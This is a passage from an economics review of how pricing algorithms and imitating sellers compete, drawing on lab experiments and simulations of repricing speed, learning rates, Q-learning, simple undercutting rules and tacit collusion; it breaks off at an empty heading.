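A year later, *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) used this argument against Friedman's claim that only profit maximizers survive competition. A firm with market power that gives up some profit lowers its own chance of survival, but if it hurts its profit-maximizing competitors more, it is still more likely to survive than they are. Suppose each of our two sellers needs 13 a month to cover its rent. When both produce 4, both stay open. When one produces 5, it earns 15 and can pay its rent, while the profit maximizer earns 12 and can't.

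The standard replicator equation does not capture this effect because it compares each type with the population average. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003) point out in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* that this rules out the evolution of spite, and they propose a version in which selection depends on local outcomes. A manager who judges a pricing agent only against the shop across the road is selecting locally in this sense.

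### Seeing rivals' profits

Laboratory markets suggest that people copy successful rivals when they can see who is successful. In *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 1997), 120 people played sellers in groups of four for 40 periods. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to produce. Total output would be 79.2 at the Nash equilibrium and 99 under perfect competition. In each period, a seller had a one-in-three chance of having to repeat its previous output. The researchers varied what the sellers knew.

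| What sellers knew besides their own profit | Average total output, last 20 periods |
|---|---|
| Demand and costs, and rivals' combined output | 82.6 |
| Demand and costs, and each rival's output and profit | 91.6 |
| Nothing | 93.6 |
| Basic facts about the market, and each rival's output and profit | 96.4 |
| Only each rival's output and profit | 138.9 |

The cleanest comparison is between the first two rows, where sellers could work out their most profitable output or have an on-screen calculator do it. Those who could also see what each rival earned produced about 11% more, which lowered the price from about 17 to 8. Only a minority seem to have been responsible, since imitating the top earner helped explain the choices of six of the 24 people in the second row.

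Sellers in the last row produced far more than the competitive output and lost money in almost every period. Huck and colleagues suspect that these people didn't understand the situation, so they ran another version that gave sellers some basic facts, such as that prices fall when total output rises. That version came close to the competitive outcome, though its average leaves out one group in which a seller produced 99 or 100 units in nearly all of the last 20 periods and drove two others to stop producing.

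No group managed to keep prices high together. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000), in *Does information about competitors’ actions increase or decrease competition*, studied markets where sellers chose prices and markets where they chose quantities. People again competed harder when they saw rivals' actions and profits than when they saw only averages.

### Rivals or peers

The effect of copying depends mostly on whom a seller copies. Suppose two towns each have the same two-seller market. In one town, a seller has raised its output from 4 units to 5 and earns 15, while its rival earns 12. In the other town, both sellers produce 4 and earn 16. If the rival compares profits within its own town, it sees 15 against its own 12 and moves to 5. But if the seller that raised its output compares itself with its counterpart in the other town, it sees 16 against its own 15 and goes back to 4. The spiteful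 move looks successful only in comparison with the rival it harms.

Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2003), in *Imitation*, studied a family of copying rules and concluded that whom one imitates matters more than how. Copying direct opponents leads to the competitive outcome, while copying people in the same position who face different opponents leads to the Nash equilibrium.

They then tested the idea on 162 people. They divided each group of nine into three markets of three sellers and reshuffled the markets in each of 60 periods. Each person chose among five options labelled a to e, which stood for outputs from 20 to 40, without knowing how payoffs worked. The Nash output was 30 and the competitive output was 40. Some people saw the choices and earnings of their direct rivals, some saw those of their peers in the other two markets, and some saw both. The researchers also simulated sellers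 who copied the top earner 80% of the time and otherwise chose at random.

| Whose results a seller saw | Simulated imitators' average output | People's average output |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rivals | 37.7 | 33.0 |
| Both | 33.6 | 31.7 |
| Peers in other markets | 30.3 | 30.3 |

The order was as predicted and the differences were statistically significant, but the effect was much smaller in people than in the simulation. Among those who watched their rivals, output was only about 30% of the way from the Nash level to the competitive level.

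Depending on the treatment, 58% to 73% of people's choices repeated something they had just seen someone do. When they copied, they picked the best performer at least three times out of four, and they were more likely to copy when the gap in earnings was large. They also copied direct rivals more readily than peers, which the researchers couldn't explain.

### Memory, costs and time

Imitate-the-best considers only the last period. A seller that also remembers the period before can compare profits before and after a change in output. If one seller moves from 4 to 5, the best result either remembers is the 16 both earned at 4, so both go back to 4. An output of 5 each survives a mistake for the same reason, since both remember earning 10. An output of 6 each also persists, because a seller that cuts back to 5 earns less than its rival. An output of 3 each doesn't, because a seller that moves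 to 4 earns 20, more than the 18 both remember. Alós-Ferrer proved in *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory* that, in general, one extra period of memory is enough for any output from Nash to competitive to persist.

Vega-Redondo's proof also requires the sellers to have identical costs. Suppose one seller's unit cost is 1 and the other's is still 2. If both are producing 6 units and the cheaper seller cuts back to 5, it earns 10 against its rival's 6, so this time the rival copies the cut. If both are producing 4, the cheaper seller can move up to 5 and the rival will copy that too. The low-cost seller can therefore raise or lower the market's output by accident. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, proved that the theorem fails with even the slightest difference in costs, and that any outcome with equal outputs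 then recurs in the long run. They then ran the experiment and found that people ended up near the competitive outcome anyway.

These experiments were short, whereas *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2012) had 72 people play 1,200 periods of four seconds each, in markets of two or three sellers. Buyers spent a fixed total of 120, and each unit cost sellers 10 to produce. Sellers saw everyone's quantities and profits but didn't know how demand worked.

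| Markets with two sellers | Median price | Median profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 periods | 14 | 24 |
| Last 400 periods | 107 | 69 |
| Nash | 20 | 40 |
| Competitive | 10 | 10 |

The results for the first 50 periods resembled those of the earlier experiments. Output then fell below the Nash level without levelling off and approached the joint monopoly level, where each seller would earn 69. Markets with three sellers moved in the same direction but much less, with the median price rising from 12.5 to 18.7, compared with a Nash price of 15.

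Friedman and colleagues estimated that people copied the top earner early on. Later, people moved towards their rivals' average output, whatever it earned, and kept changing output in the same direction as long as their own profit was rising. When everyone follows these two rules, expanding ends up lowering a seller's profit, because the others soon expand too, and cutting back ends up raising it. People never learned to calculate their best response. They seem to have stopped copying the top earner because it earned them so little.

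Sellers may therefore stop copying the top earner if the market lasts long enough and they can change how they learn, which an agent can't do if its owner has fixed its learning rule. An agent that reprices every 15 minutes would complete 1,200 periods in 12.5 days, though slow sales would make its results harder to interpret than those in the laboratory.

### Why an imitator is hard to beat

Copying the top earner has one advantage. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008) had more than 600 people, most of them on the internet, play 40 rounds against a computer seller that followed one of five learning rules. People weren't told which rule they faced. The price was 109 minus total output, each unit cost 1 to produce, and the Nash output was 36 for each seller.

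They beat four of the five rules. Against a computer that always chose the best response to their last output, internet players produced 52 units on average and the computer cut back to 28. One player did even better by flooding the market with 108 units so that the computer stopped producing, earning good profits over the next three rounds at 70, 54 and 42 units, and then repeating the cycle. This cycle earns about 1,520 a round on average, compared with 1,296 at the Nash equilibrium.

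The exception was the computer that copied the most profitable seller. It produced 48 units on average against people's 46 and earned more than they did, but both sides did badly. People earned less than half as much against it as against the best-response computer, and not even the most successful person reached the Nash profit. Some people learned to start low when they played again, and the share who opened with 30 units or fewer rose from 1% to 16%.

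Three of the four experimenters then asked whether anyone could have beaten it. In *Unbeatable Imitation*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) considered a rule that copies the opponent's last move only if the opponent earned more in that round. They matched it against the toughest opponent they could define, one that knows the rule, never makes a mistake, has unlimited patience and cares only about its total lead over the imitator. In many two-player games, that lead can never exceed the largest lead possible in a single round, however long the two play.

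The two-seller market shows why. Suppose each output q scores 12q − q², so 4 scores 32, 5 scores 35 and 6 scores 36. One seller's profit lead over the other in any round is the difference between their scores. An opponent facing an imitator at 4 can move to 5 and lead by 3, then move to 6 and lead by 1 after the imitator copies 5. It can also move directly to 6 and lead by 4. The total lead is 4 either way. The imitator then copies 6, and because no output scores higher, the opponent never leads again.

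An opponent can exploit the imitation rule without limit only if the payoff differences between the two players contain a cycle like rock, paper, scissors. An imitator that loses to paper will copy it next round, so the opponent plays scissors, and can keep winning this way every round. Duersch and colleagues show that there is no such cycle in quantity competition with a straight-line demand curve or in a standard model of price competition between similar goods.

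"Unbeatable" refers only to the lead. Two imitators who make occasional mistakes end up producing 6 each and earn nothing, while two sellers who respond optimally to each other earn 16 each. Whether selection favours imitators therefore depends on whom they meet. If an imitator settles at 6 against a best-responder, which cuts back to 3, the imitator earns 18 and the best-responder earns 9. In a large population that meets in random pairs, a rare imitator does better than the best-responders, who earn 16 from each other, but a population of only imitators would earn nothing. Under the replicator equation, the population settles at 2 imitators in every 11 sellers, about 18%.

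### When sellers set prices

The slide matters for pricing agents only if it also happens when sellers choose prices. Schipper's *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (2001) extended Vega-Redondo's result to several other games, including price competition between sellers of complementary products, such as printers and ink. But most rivals on a marketplace sell substitutes. In the earlier example of two sellers whose goods are similar but not identical, each seller earns $18.75 at the Nash price of $4.50.

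If one seller cuts its price to $4, it earns $18 and its rival earns $16.25, so an imitator would copy the cut. The price keeps falling to about $3.67, where each seller earns $13.89, and stops there because a seller that cuts further earns less than its rival. Imitation costs the sellers about a quarter of their profit, but the price falls only a third of the way from the Nash price to cost because customers are loyal to one product or the other.

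This assumes sellers can see each other's profits, which real shops rarely can. On Amazon, a seller can see rivals' prices and who holds the main purchase button. Amazon also publishes sales ranks, but they are by product, so two shops selling the same kettle on the same page share a rank, and neither knows what the other paid its supplier.

Copying whichever shop appears to sell most would be worse. In the example with similar goods, the cheaper seller always sells more, so copying the bestseller keeps lowering the price until it reaches the minimum each owner has entered. If both sellers charge $3.67 and one cuts its price to $3, it sells 10.3 units to the rival's 7 but makes less profit than the rival.

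Price matching looks like imitation, but a rule that matches the lowest price follows a rival whether or not the rival's price made money. It can also follow the lowest price back up. It resembles the later behaviour of Friedman and colleagues' players more than the early phase that drove prices down.

### Vendors see what sellers can't

A vendor with hundreds of clients may know each client's prices and sales, and perhaps its costs. It could copy the settings of its most successful clients' agents to all the others. If it picked the winner within each market, it would be copying direct rivals and spreading spiteful pricing. If it compared clients in similar positions in different markets, as some participants did in the experiment by Apesteguia and colleagues, an agent that had driven down profits in its own market would look worse than one that hadn't.

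A vendor with clients in many towns or product categories would naturally pool them, so the comparison with peers seems more likely. But vendors don't generally publish how they choose their default settings. Pooling can also mislead the vendor, since the highest earner may owe its profits to loyal customers rather than to its agent.

A vendor that supplies several rivals in one market has another reason to avoid spite. When one seller moves from 4 to 5, the two clients' combined profit falls from 32 to 27, so a vendor that wants to keep both subscriptions has little to gain from the move.

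### Do language-model sellers try to win?

Language-model agents could be spiteful without any copying if they cared about beating their rivals. Lee's market of four sellers contains a hint of this, since DeepSeek earned the most in mixed markets but did poorly against copies of itself. But DeepSeek may have been undercutting for its own gain. To call this spite, we'd need to know that it could have earned more against the same rivals by pricing differently, which a ranking of profits doesn't show.

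Tian's procedure generated advice for its sellers to think about how far their prices were from the rival's. This attention to relative prices went with steadier prices above the competitive level, so it doesn't look like spite either. The people who kept undercutting Normann and colleagues' algorithm at a cost to themselves are clearer evidence of spite.

A researcher could easily test this directly by placing a language-model agent in the two-seller market with both sellers producing 4, telling it that the rival will stay at 4, and asking for its next output. An agent that maximizes its own profit stays at 4 and earns 16. An agent that aims to out-earn its rival produces more than 4, and one that maximizes only its lead produces 6, earning 12 while its rival earns 8. Running the test with and without showing the rival's profit would reproduce the comparison that Huck and colleagues made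 with people.

### High prices where spite predicts low ones

Most findings about pricing algorithms don't fit spiteful pricing, which would push prices below the Nash level. Q-learning agents in simulation, several language models in Lee's market and the German petrol stations all ended up with prices or margins above what ordinary competition would give.

Unlike an imitator, a Q-learner compares the profits it has earned at different prices and ignores its rival's profit. If it moves from 4 to 5 while its rival stays put, its profit falls from 16 to 15, which makes it more likely to go back. In the experiments that produced the highest prices, the Q-learners also remembered the last prices.

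This is good evidence that such agents don't learn spitefully, but it tells us little about how firms choose among agents. A manager can reintroduce the comparison with rivals. When two shops produce 4 units each, each has 50% of the market and earns 16. If one shop's agent produces 5 units instead, that shop's share rises to 56% but its profit falls to 15. A manager who rewards market share would keep the agent that produces 5. If the rival's manager does the same, their choices will push the price down to the competitive level, even though neither agent is trying to beat the other.

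The German petrol data offer a weak check on this. If stations had been choosing software that helped them out-earn the station next door, margins should have fallen where only one of two neighbouring stations used it. Assad and colleagues found no change in average margins in those markets. Owners may have judged their software by something other than how they did against the station next door, or none of the software available to them may have priced spitefully.

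## Do sellers gain by repricing or learning faster?

A manager who judges a pricing agent against a competitor will probably want a fast one, but speed can mean three things. Repricing frequency is how often the agent may change its price. Learning rate is how far each new result moves its strategy. Revision frequency is how often the firm rewrites or replaces the algorithm, so it describes the firm more than the agent. For example, a kettle seller's agent might reprice every 15 minutes, move its demand estimate a tenth of the way towards each day's result, and get new rules twice a year.

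Firms can buy faster repricing. In a letter to the UK's competition authority, the economists MacKay and Brown cite a vendor that charges $79 a month to reprice hourly and $249 a month to react to rivals' price changes within 90 seconds.

### Why a slow seller raises its price against a fast one

Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, work through an example with two sellers of similar goods that cost nothing to make. Each seller's unit sales equal 1 minus its own price plus its rival's price. If the rival charges p, a seller earns most by charging (1 + p)/2. When both reprice at the same time, each charges 1 and earns 1.

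Now suppose one seller can reprice at any moment and the other only once a week. If the slow seller posts a price p, the fast one immediately charges (1 + p)/2. When the slow seller posts 1.50, the fast one charges 1.25, and the slow seller earns 1.125. If the fast seller stayed at 1.25, the slow seller's best price would be 1.125. But the fast seller would respond to that cut by dropping to about 1.06, leaving the slow seller earning about 1.05. So the slow seller stays at 1.50.

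| Repricing | Prices | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both equally often | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| One twice as often | 1.20 (slow) and 1.10 (fast) | 1.08 and 1.21 |
| One in real time | 1.50 (slow) and 1.25 (fast) | 1.13 and 1.56 |

Both sellers gain when one reprices faster than the other, and the faster one gains more. If both are slow, one of them would pay up to 21% of its profit to reprice twice as often. If both are fast, one would pay up to 8% to slow down again, although this helps its rival even more.

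As with spiteful pricing, the result of selection depends on whom a seller compares itself with. If sellers meet in random pairs and agents spread by profit, as in the replicator equation, fast agents earn more than slow ones until they make up about 72% of the population, and less beyond that, so the mix settles there. But if each seller copies whichever of the two earns more, the slow seller always switches to fast, and both go back to earning 1. A seller who moved to the slower plan would earn 8% more but see its rival earn 21% more. Many participants in Normann and colleagues' experiment gave up a profitable algorithm when they could see something similar.

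A firm testing a fast agent might also stop the test too early. While the slow seller still charges 1, the fast seller's best price is also 1, so it earns nothing extra. The 21% gain comes only after the rival has understood the new situation and raised its price. After that, the gain takes about two weeks to detect, even with daily noise of 20%.

### Five online retailers

Brown and MacKay also collected hourly prices of allergy medicines at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. They label the retailers A to E without revealing which is which. Two could change prices within the hour, one changed them once a day in the early morning, and two changed them once a week, just after midnight on Sunday.

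The fast retailers reacted to the slow ones. When retailer D changed the price of a product, A made about 13% more price changes to that product over the next 72 hours than it otherwise would have, and B made about 34% more. Faster retailers also charged less for identical products. The last two columns of the table come from a model that Brown and MacKay fitted to the retailers' prices and estimated market shares.

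| Retailer | Repricing | Price compared with A | Price compared with A if all repriced together (model) | Profit gain from the difference in speeds (model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Within the hour | – | – | 22.0% |
| B | Within the hour | +6.6% | +2% | 6.4% |
| C | Daily | +9.6% | +8% | 11.1% |
| D | Weekly | +28% | +32% | 4.5% |
| E | Weekly | +33% | +36% | 3.8% |

The large price gaps are weaker evidence for the theory than they look. In the model, D and E would charge about a third more than A even if all five sellers repriced together, because many of their customers wouldn't shop elsewhere. Differences in repricing speed raise the average price by about 5%, and they raise A's price more than D's or E's. The model also assumes that all five sellers pay the same for their stock, and it estimates market shares from Google searches.

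Faster sellers don't always profit more either. The daily repricer gains more than B, which reprices within the hour, so a retailer that copied B's software for its speed would have copied the wrong feature.

### Undercutting and resetting

Marketplace sellers who start using repricing software usually lower their prices. Musolff found in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* that they cut prices by about 17% and that market prices fell by about 10%. In Brown and MacKay's model, both sellers' prices rise when one can reprice faster than the other. But that model assumes similar goods and a slower rival who plans ahead, whereas marketplace sellers often offer the identical product and compete for the same purchase button.

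Vendors responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price in the hope that rivals will follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted such a strategy. Musolff's model of sellers who delegate pricing to such rules implies that the average price over a cycle of undercutting and resetting is the monopoly price. These cycles were fairly rare in the data, even among products where at least one seller used a repricer.

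Resetting to a high price helps the rival more than the seller who does it. Suppose two shops take turns repricing a kettle that costs them $24, and the cheaper shop sells ten before the next move. If both undercut by $1 at a time and neither will go below $25, they end up splitting the buyers at $25, and each earns $20 over four moves. Now suppose the first shop jumps back to $30 whenever undercutting would take it below $27. While it is at $30, the second shop sells at $27 and then raises its price to $29. The first shop undercuts it at $28, and the second then undercuts at $27. Over these four moves the first shop earns $40 and the second $110. Smaller price steps would narrow the gap. But if the first shop copied its more successful rival, it would stop resetting, and both would go back to earning $20 over four moves.

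Selection among marketplace sellers may therefore favour undercutting, even though resetting makes the market profitable. A seller that compares its own profit before and after resetting could discover the benefit, since its profit doubles from $20 to $40. In a doctoral thesis, Bramante experimented with a custom-built repricer on an online marketplace. The commercial repricers it competed with were often less sophisticated than expected, but even simple ones could behave collusively under some market conditions.

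### Agents that reprice at different moments

Whether sellers reprice at the same time also affects agents that learn by trial and error. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) simulated two Q-learning sellers that repriced at random times, and varied how often they repriced together. When the agents had no memory of prices, high prices disappeared as the two repriced together less often. Agents that remembered only the rival's average price since their own last move kept prices high only when their timing closely matched. Agents that could see the rival's current price kept prices high almost regardless of timing.

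The same learning rule can therefore earn a lot or a little depending on the repricing schedule, which people don't usually think of as part of the agent. A vendor that updated all its clients' prices on the hour would create the conditions in which these agents learn to charge more. Governments sometimes impose synchronized pricing. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices once a day, all at the same time, and Conjeaud and colleagues read the academic evidence as pointing to higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany's noon rule lines up price rises in a similar way, and it also came with higher margins.

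Slowing both sellers equally seems to matter much less. Tadigotla (2026), in *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?*, trained pairs of Q-learners that could reprice either every period or every third period. In the simplest market, with identical sellers and constant costs, their joint profit was 0.551 either way. Both sellers in a pair could always reprice equally often, so the simulation can't show what a seller gains by being faster than its rival.

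### Choosing how fast to learn

An agent that reprices every minute may still learn slowly. Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, study a meta-game in which two firms each choose their algorithm's learning rate once, and then collect whatever profits the algorithms make. Each algorithm charges either a high or a low price. A firm's profits in their example are:

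| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges high | 8 | −3 |
| Firm charges low | 9 | −1 |

The low price always earns more, by 1 against a high-priced rival and by 2 against a low-priced one. Each algorithm stores only its probability of charging the high price, which starts at 0.9. It continuously lowers this probability at a speed of half its learning rate times the gain from switching to the low price. The gain is 2 − y, where y is the rival's probability of charging the high price. With a learning rate of 1, the probability initially falls at 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55 per unit of time. Both algorithms always end up at the low price, so the firms' choices affect only how long high prices last. Firms discount later profits at a rate of 1 per unit of time.

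A firm can earn less by dropping to the low price as fast as possible. A quick drop raises the rival's gain from doing the same, from about 1 towards 2, so the rival's algorithm speeds up. The firm then has less time to sell at the low price while its rival still charges the high one. If the rival's rate is 1, the firm does best with a rate of about 0.91. The rival would then want to slow down too, and the process ends when both choose about 0.48, where neither gains by changing.

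Solving the paper's equations for two learning rates gives these discounted profits for the firm:

| | Rival's rate is 0.48 | Rival's rate is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's rate is 0.48 | 4.29 | 2.46 |
| Firm's rate is 1 | 4.24 | 2.52 |

A firm's own learning rate barely changes its profit, but its rival's changes it by about 70%. When one firm learns fast and the other slowly, the fast firm earns 4.24 and the slow one 2.46. A manager who compared these profits would conclude that fast learning is far better and copy it. Both firms would then earn 2.52, instead of the 4.29 each would earn if both learned slowly. In a large population that meets in random pairs, slow learners earn more than fast ones only if they already make up more than about 56% of the population.

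The result reverses when undercutting a high-priced rival gains more than undercutting a low-priced one. For example, if the 9 in the profit table becomes 11 and the −3 becomes −2, switching to the low price gains 3 against a high-priced rival and 1 against a low-priced one. A firm that drops its price quickly lowers the rival's incentive to follow, so the rival keeps its high price for longer. Learning faster therefore raises a firm's profit both directly and by slowing the rival, whatever the rival's learning rate. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that no pair of rates is an equilibrium in this case, because each firm always wants to learn a little faster. If the software has a maximum rate, both firms choose it. Selection would favour fast learners here under either kind of comparison.

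Slow learning isn't guaranteed even when undercutting a low-priced rival gains more. The proof also requires that a firm lose enough when its rival switches to the low price, and it covers only certain starting points. When a slow equilibrium exists, the learning rates are proportional to the discount rate, so more patient firms choose slower algorithms. The researchers find, in work they describe as ongoing, that firms near a stable outcome always prefer to learn faster, so slow learners should have an advantage only while prices are still falling.

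A firm would almost certainly not find the best rate by experiment. Against a rival with a rate of 1, moving from 1 to 0.91 raises profit by only about 0.06%. With daily noise of 20%, a standard test would need nearly 5,000 years per agent to detect that. Prices also fall from their high level only once in each market, so the firm can't repeat the fall with a different rate. Firms probably use whatever rate their vendor set. A vendor that supplies both rivals in many markets could at least see that pairs of slow learners earn more than pairs of fast ones.

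### Leaving the algorithm alone

A pricing rule that is rarely revised commits the seller to a set response to its rival's price. Suppose both sellers in Brown and MacKay's example give their pricing agents the rule "charge 1 plus a third of the rival's price". Both prices settle at 1.50, and each seller earns 1.50 instead of 1. A seller who abandons the rule for some other price does worse, because the rival's rule responds to every change. The two agents are equally fast, and if each seller could instead choose a new price at every moment, both would earn 1. Unmonitored rules can also go badly wrong. Brown and MacKay mention a retailer on Amazon that set its price for a book at 0.9983 times its rival's, while the rival charged 1.270589 times the retailer's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, until the book cost nearly $24 million.

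Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, ask which pricing algorithms sellers would choose if they could revise them only at random times. In their model, an algorithm sets the seller's price based on the rival's current price and reacts almost instantly. A seller who gets a chance to revise can first test the rival's algorithm with a few quick price changes. With two possible prices, there are four algorithms: always high, always low, copy the rival (tit-for-tat), and do the opposite of the rival.

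With the same profits of 8, 9, −3 and −1, suppose seller A's algorithm always charges the low price and seller B gets a chance to revise its own. B earns −1 whether it chooses always low or tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat copies A's low price. When A next gets a chance to revise, it can do no better than −1 against always low, but if B chose tit-for-tat, A can switch to the high price, B's algorithm will copy it, and both will earn 8. So B loses nothing by choosing tit-for-tat and eventually earns 8 instead of −1.

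Always charging the low price therefore can't be an equilibrium, although it is one in the standard theory of repeated games. In the two-price model, sellers always end up at the monopoly price if undercutting a low-priced rival gains more than undercutting a high-priced one. This same condition makes slow learning possible. With more than two prices, at least one seller eventually earns close to the monopoly profit or more. These results assume that a seller looks ahead and responds only to the rival's current algorithm. When Lamba and Zhuk let sellers respond to the whole history, many more outcomes became possible, including some with continuing conflict.

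Selection can follow part of the same path without foresight. In a population that always charges the low price, a newcomer playing tit-for-tat earns −1 like everyone else, but two of these newcomers can earn 8 from each other if one of them starts high. Always charging the low price therefore fails the second condition for evolutionary stability. Tit-for-tat isn't stable either, because agents that always charge the high price do just as well among tit-for-tat agents. If always-high agents became common by chance, low-priced agents could exploit them, and the market could slide back to low prices.

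The model gives both sellers the same revision frequency, so it doesn't show which frequency would spread. In the example, A's chance to revise matters more to B than B's own. Until A revises, B earns exactly the same with tit-for-tat as with always low, so measuring profits more precisely wouldn't help B tell them apart. Lamba and Zhuk use five revisions a year as an illustration, which makes the average wait about ten weeks. At that rate, a six-week trial of the two algorithms would end before A's next revision about 56% of the time.

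## Do sellers gain from a more sophisticated pricing algorithm?

A seller can change the kind of algorithm it runs without changing its speed. Repricing services sell everything from a rule that undercuts the cheapest rival to software that learns from the seller's own sales. Several research teams have tested whether the learning software earns more. They treat the choice as a meta-game, in which each seller's move is to pick an algorithm.

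### A simple rule against a learner

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing*, found that a seller facing a Q-learning rival often earns more with a simple rule than with Q-learning. In their basic simulation, two sellers offered similar products that cost 1 to make. Each chose among ten prices, from the Nash price of 1.47 to the monopoly price of 1.92. The simple rule was to charge one step less than the rival's last price. Over 100 runs, a seller that used Q-learning ended up charging 1.79 and earned 0.320 a period. A seller that used the rule charged 1.87 and earned 0.361, 13% more.

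Wang and colleagues trace the difference to what happens when both sellers explore at once. Against a rival that chooses at random, the best reply is the third-lowest of the ten prices, so both algorithms begin with high estimates for low prices. As the random choices die out, both sellers charge low prices and earn less from them than they did at first. The estimates for low prices fall until medium prices look better, and both sellers move up. Medium prices are then reasonably profitable because the rival charges them too, so the algorithms stay there instead of trying higher prices.

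A rival that follows a fixed rule stays the same while the Q-learner learns. The rival always charges one step less than the Q-learner did in the previous period, so when the Q-learner cuts its price, it only brings the rival's price down too. The Q-learner learns that the monopoly price earns it the most, and it keeps charging that price even after the researchers force the rival to make a deep cut. The rival charges slightly less and gets more than half of the customers.

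The Q-learner also settled much sooner against the rule than against another Q-learner, after about 40,000 periods instead of 350,000. At 15 minutes a period, that is about one year instead of ten. Part of this gap arises because the researchers made random choices die out almost seven times faster in the market with the rule. After 40,000 periods, two competing Q-learners still chose 55% of their prices at random, compared with 2% for the Q-learner facing the rule. The faster drop in randomness probably doesn't explain the difference in profit, since den Boer and colleagues found that it makes pairs of Q-learners cooperate less.

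Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with two more sophisticated methods based on neural networks, and the rule still raised the seller's profit, by 15% against one and 34% against the other. They also estimated demand for five similar products from the clicks and purchases of about 25,000 shoppers on the Chinese site JD.com. In that market the rule earned one seller 4.9% more than Q-learning, or 9% more with the best size of undercut. Three of the other sellers already used rules, but Wang and colleagues had each rule undercut only the Q-learning sellers. In a real market the rules might also undercut each other, which would remove much of the gain.

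The Q-learner keeps its price high only if it gives enough weight to future profit. Suppose there are only two prices, and the rival always matches the Q-learner's last one. In one example from Wang and colleagues' model, each seller earns 0.500 a period when both charge the high price and 0.444 when both charge the low price, and a seller that cuts alone earns 0.556. A cut earns the Q-learner an extra 0.056 once, then loses it 0.056 in every later period because the rival has matched it. So the Q-learner keeps its price high if it values next period's profit at least half as much as this period's. Shops that reprice several times a day easily meet this condition, because they value tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's.

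### One of each

Whether the rule would spread through a market depends on what happens when competing sellers both use it. Each entry in this table is a seller's profit per period.

| | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Seller uses Q-learning | 0.320 | 0.312 |
| Seller uses the rule | 0.361 | 0.223 |

The left column comes from the simulations. The right column is calculated from the same demand formula, assuming that two sellers using the rule undercut each other until they reach the Nash price and stop. A seller does better with the rule if its rival uses Q-learning, and better with Q-learning if its rival uses the rule. One seller using the rule and the other using Q-learning is an equilibrium, since neither gains by switching. Wang and colleagues work out the general conditions for such an equilibrium in a December 2025 revision.

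In a large population whose members meet in random pairs, the replicator equation predicts that the share of sellers using the rule settles at about 32%. Sellers do worse if they copy whichever of the two earns more. The seller using Q-learning earns 0.312 while the seller using the rule earns 0.361, so the first switches to the rule and both then earn 0.223.

### Nearly identical products

The undercutting rule depends on customers who stay with the more expensive seller, because their purchases reward the Q-learner for keeping its price high. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, which costs them $24. In each period, all ten buyers go to the cheaper shop, and none will pay more than $30. One shop always charges a dollar less than the other's last price. If the other shop, which uses Q-learning, stays at $30, it sells nothing.

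The learning shop can do better by dropping its price to $28 while the rule is still at $29, which earns it $40. The rule then moves to $27, and the learning shop drops to $26 and earns $20. When the rule moves to $25, another cut would earn the learning shop nothing, so it goes back to $30. The shop with the rule earns $10 that period, and the cycle starts again. Over the three periods, the learning shop earns $60 and the shop with the rule earns $10. If the learning shop had stayed at $30, the shop with the rule would have earned $150.

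Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle, and it resembles the way marketplace sellers undercut each other and then reset their prices. In the 2023 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues found that the rule came out ahead at every degree of product similarity they tested, with the largest lead when the products were most alike. In the 2025 revision, they report that similar products trigger these cycles instead. A seller on a marketplace where several shops sell the same item therefore shouldn't count on the 13%.

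### Learning from prices nobody charged

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compared three versions of a learning algorithm. The more sophisticated versions inferred more from each sale. Two sellers of identical goods each had a unit cost of 2 and could charge up to 10. The algorithms ignored future profits and had no memory of past prices, so they couldn't punish a price cut. The two sellers always used the same version as each other.

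| What the algorithm learns from | Median final price | Range over 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The profit at the price it charged | 8.34 | 5.06 to 10 |
| The same, plus the knowledge that higher prices never sell more | 2.13 | 2.03 to 3.84 |
| The profit that every possible price would have earned | 2.13 | 2.13 |

The least informed algorithms ended up with by far the highest prices. Each started with overly high profit estimates for all 100 prices, tried the prices one after another, and lowered its estimate whenever a price earned less than expected. Eventually both charged the same price when their estimates for every other price had fallen below what they were earning, so they stayed there. In one run, they settled at 8.89, where each seller earned about 3.45. A seller that cut its price by one step would have won the whole market and earned 6.79. Neither algorithm did so, because each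 had formed its estimates for lower prices while its rival was charging less.

An algorithm that calculates what every price would have earned would immediately undercut a less informed rival that stayed at 8.89, nearly doubling its own profit. Asker and colleagues didn't simulate such a mixed market, but their updating rule implies that the better-informed algorithm could enter a market of simple ones and spread. Once both sellers used it, each would earn about 0.06.

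Their longer paper, *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (2022), tests other ways to lower prices. Random experimentation does little and takes a lot of computing time, while going from two sellers to five removes most of the effect. If the algorithms value future profits and remember the last prices, the better-informed ones also reach supracompetitive prices, though lower than the simple algorithms' prices. Asker and colleagues expect real algorithms to lie between the extremes, depending on how much a firm invests in design and what data it can get.

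### Choosing the settings of a Q-learner

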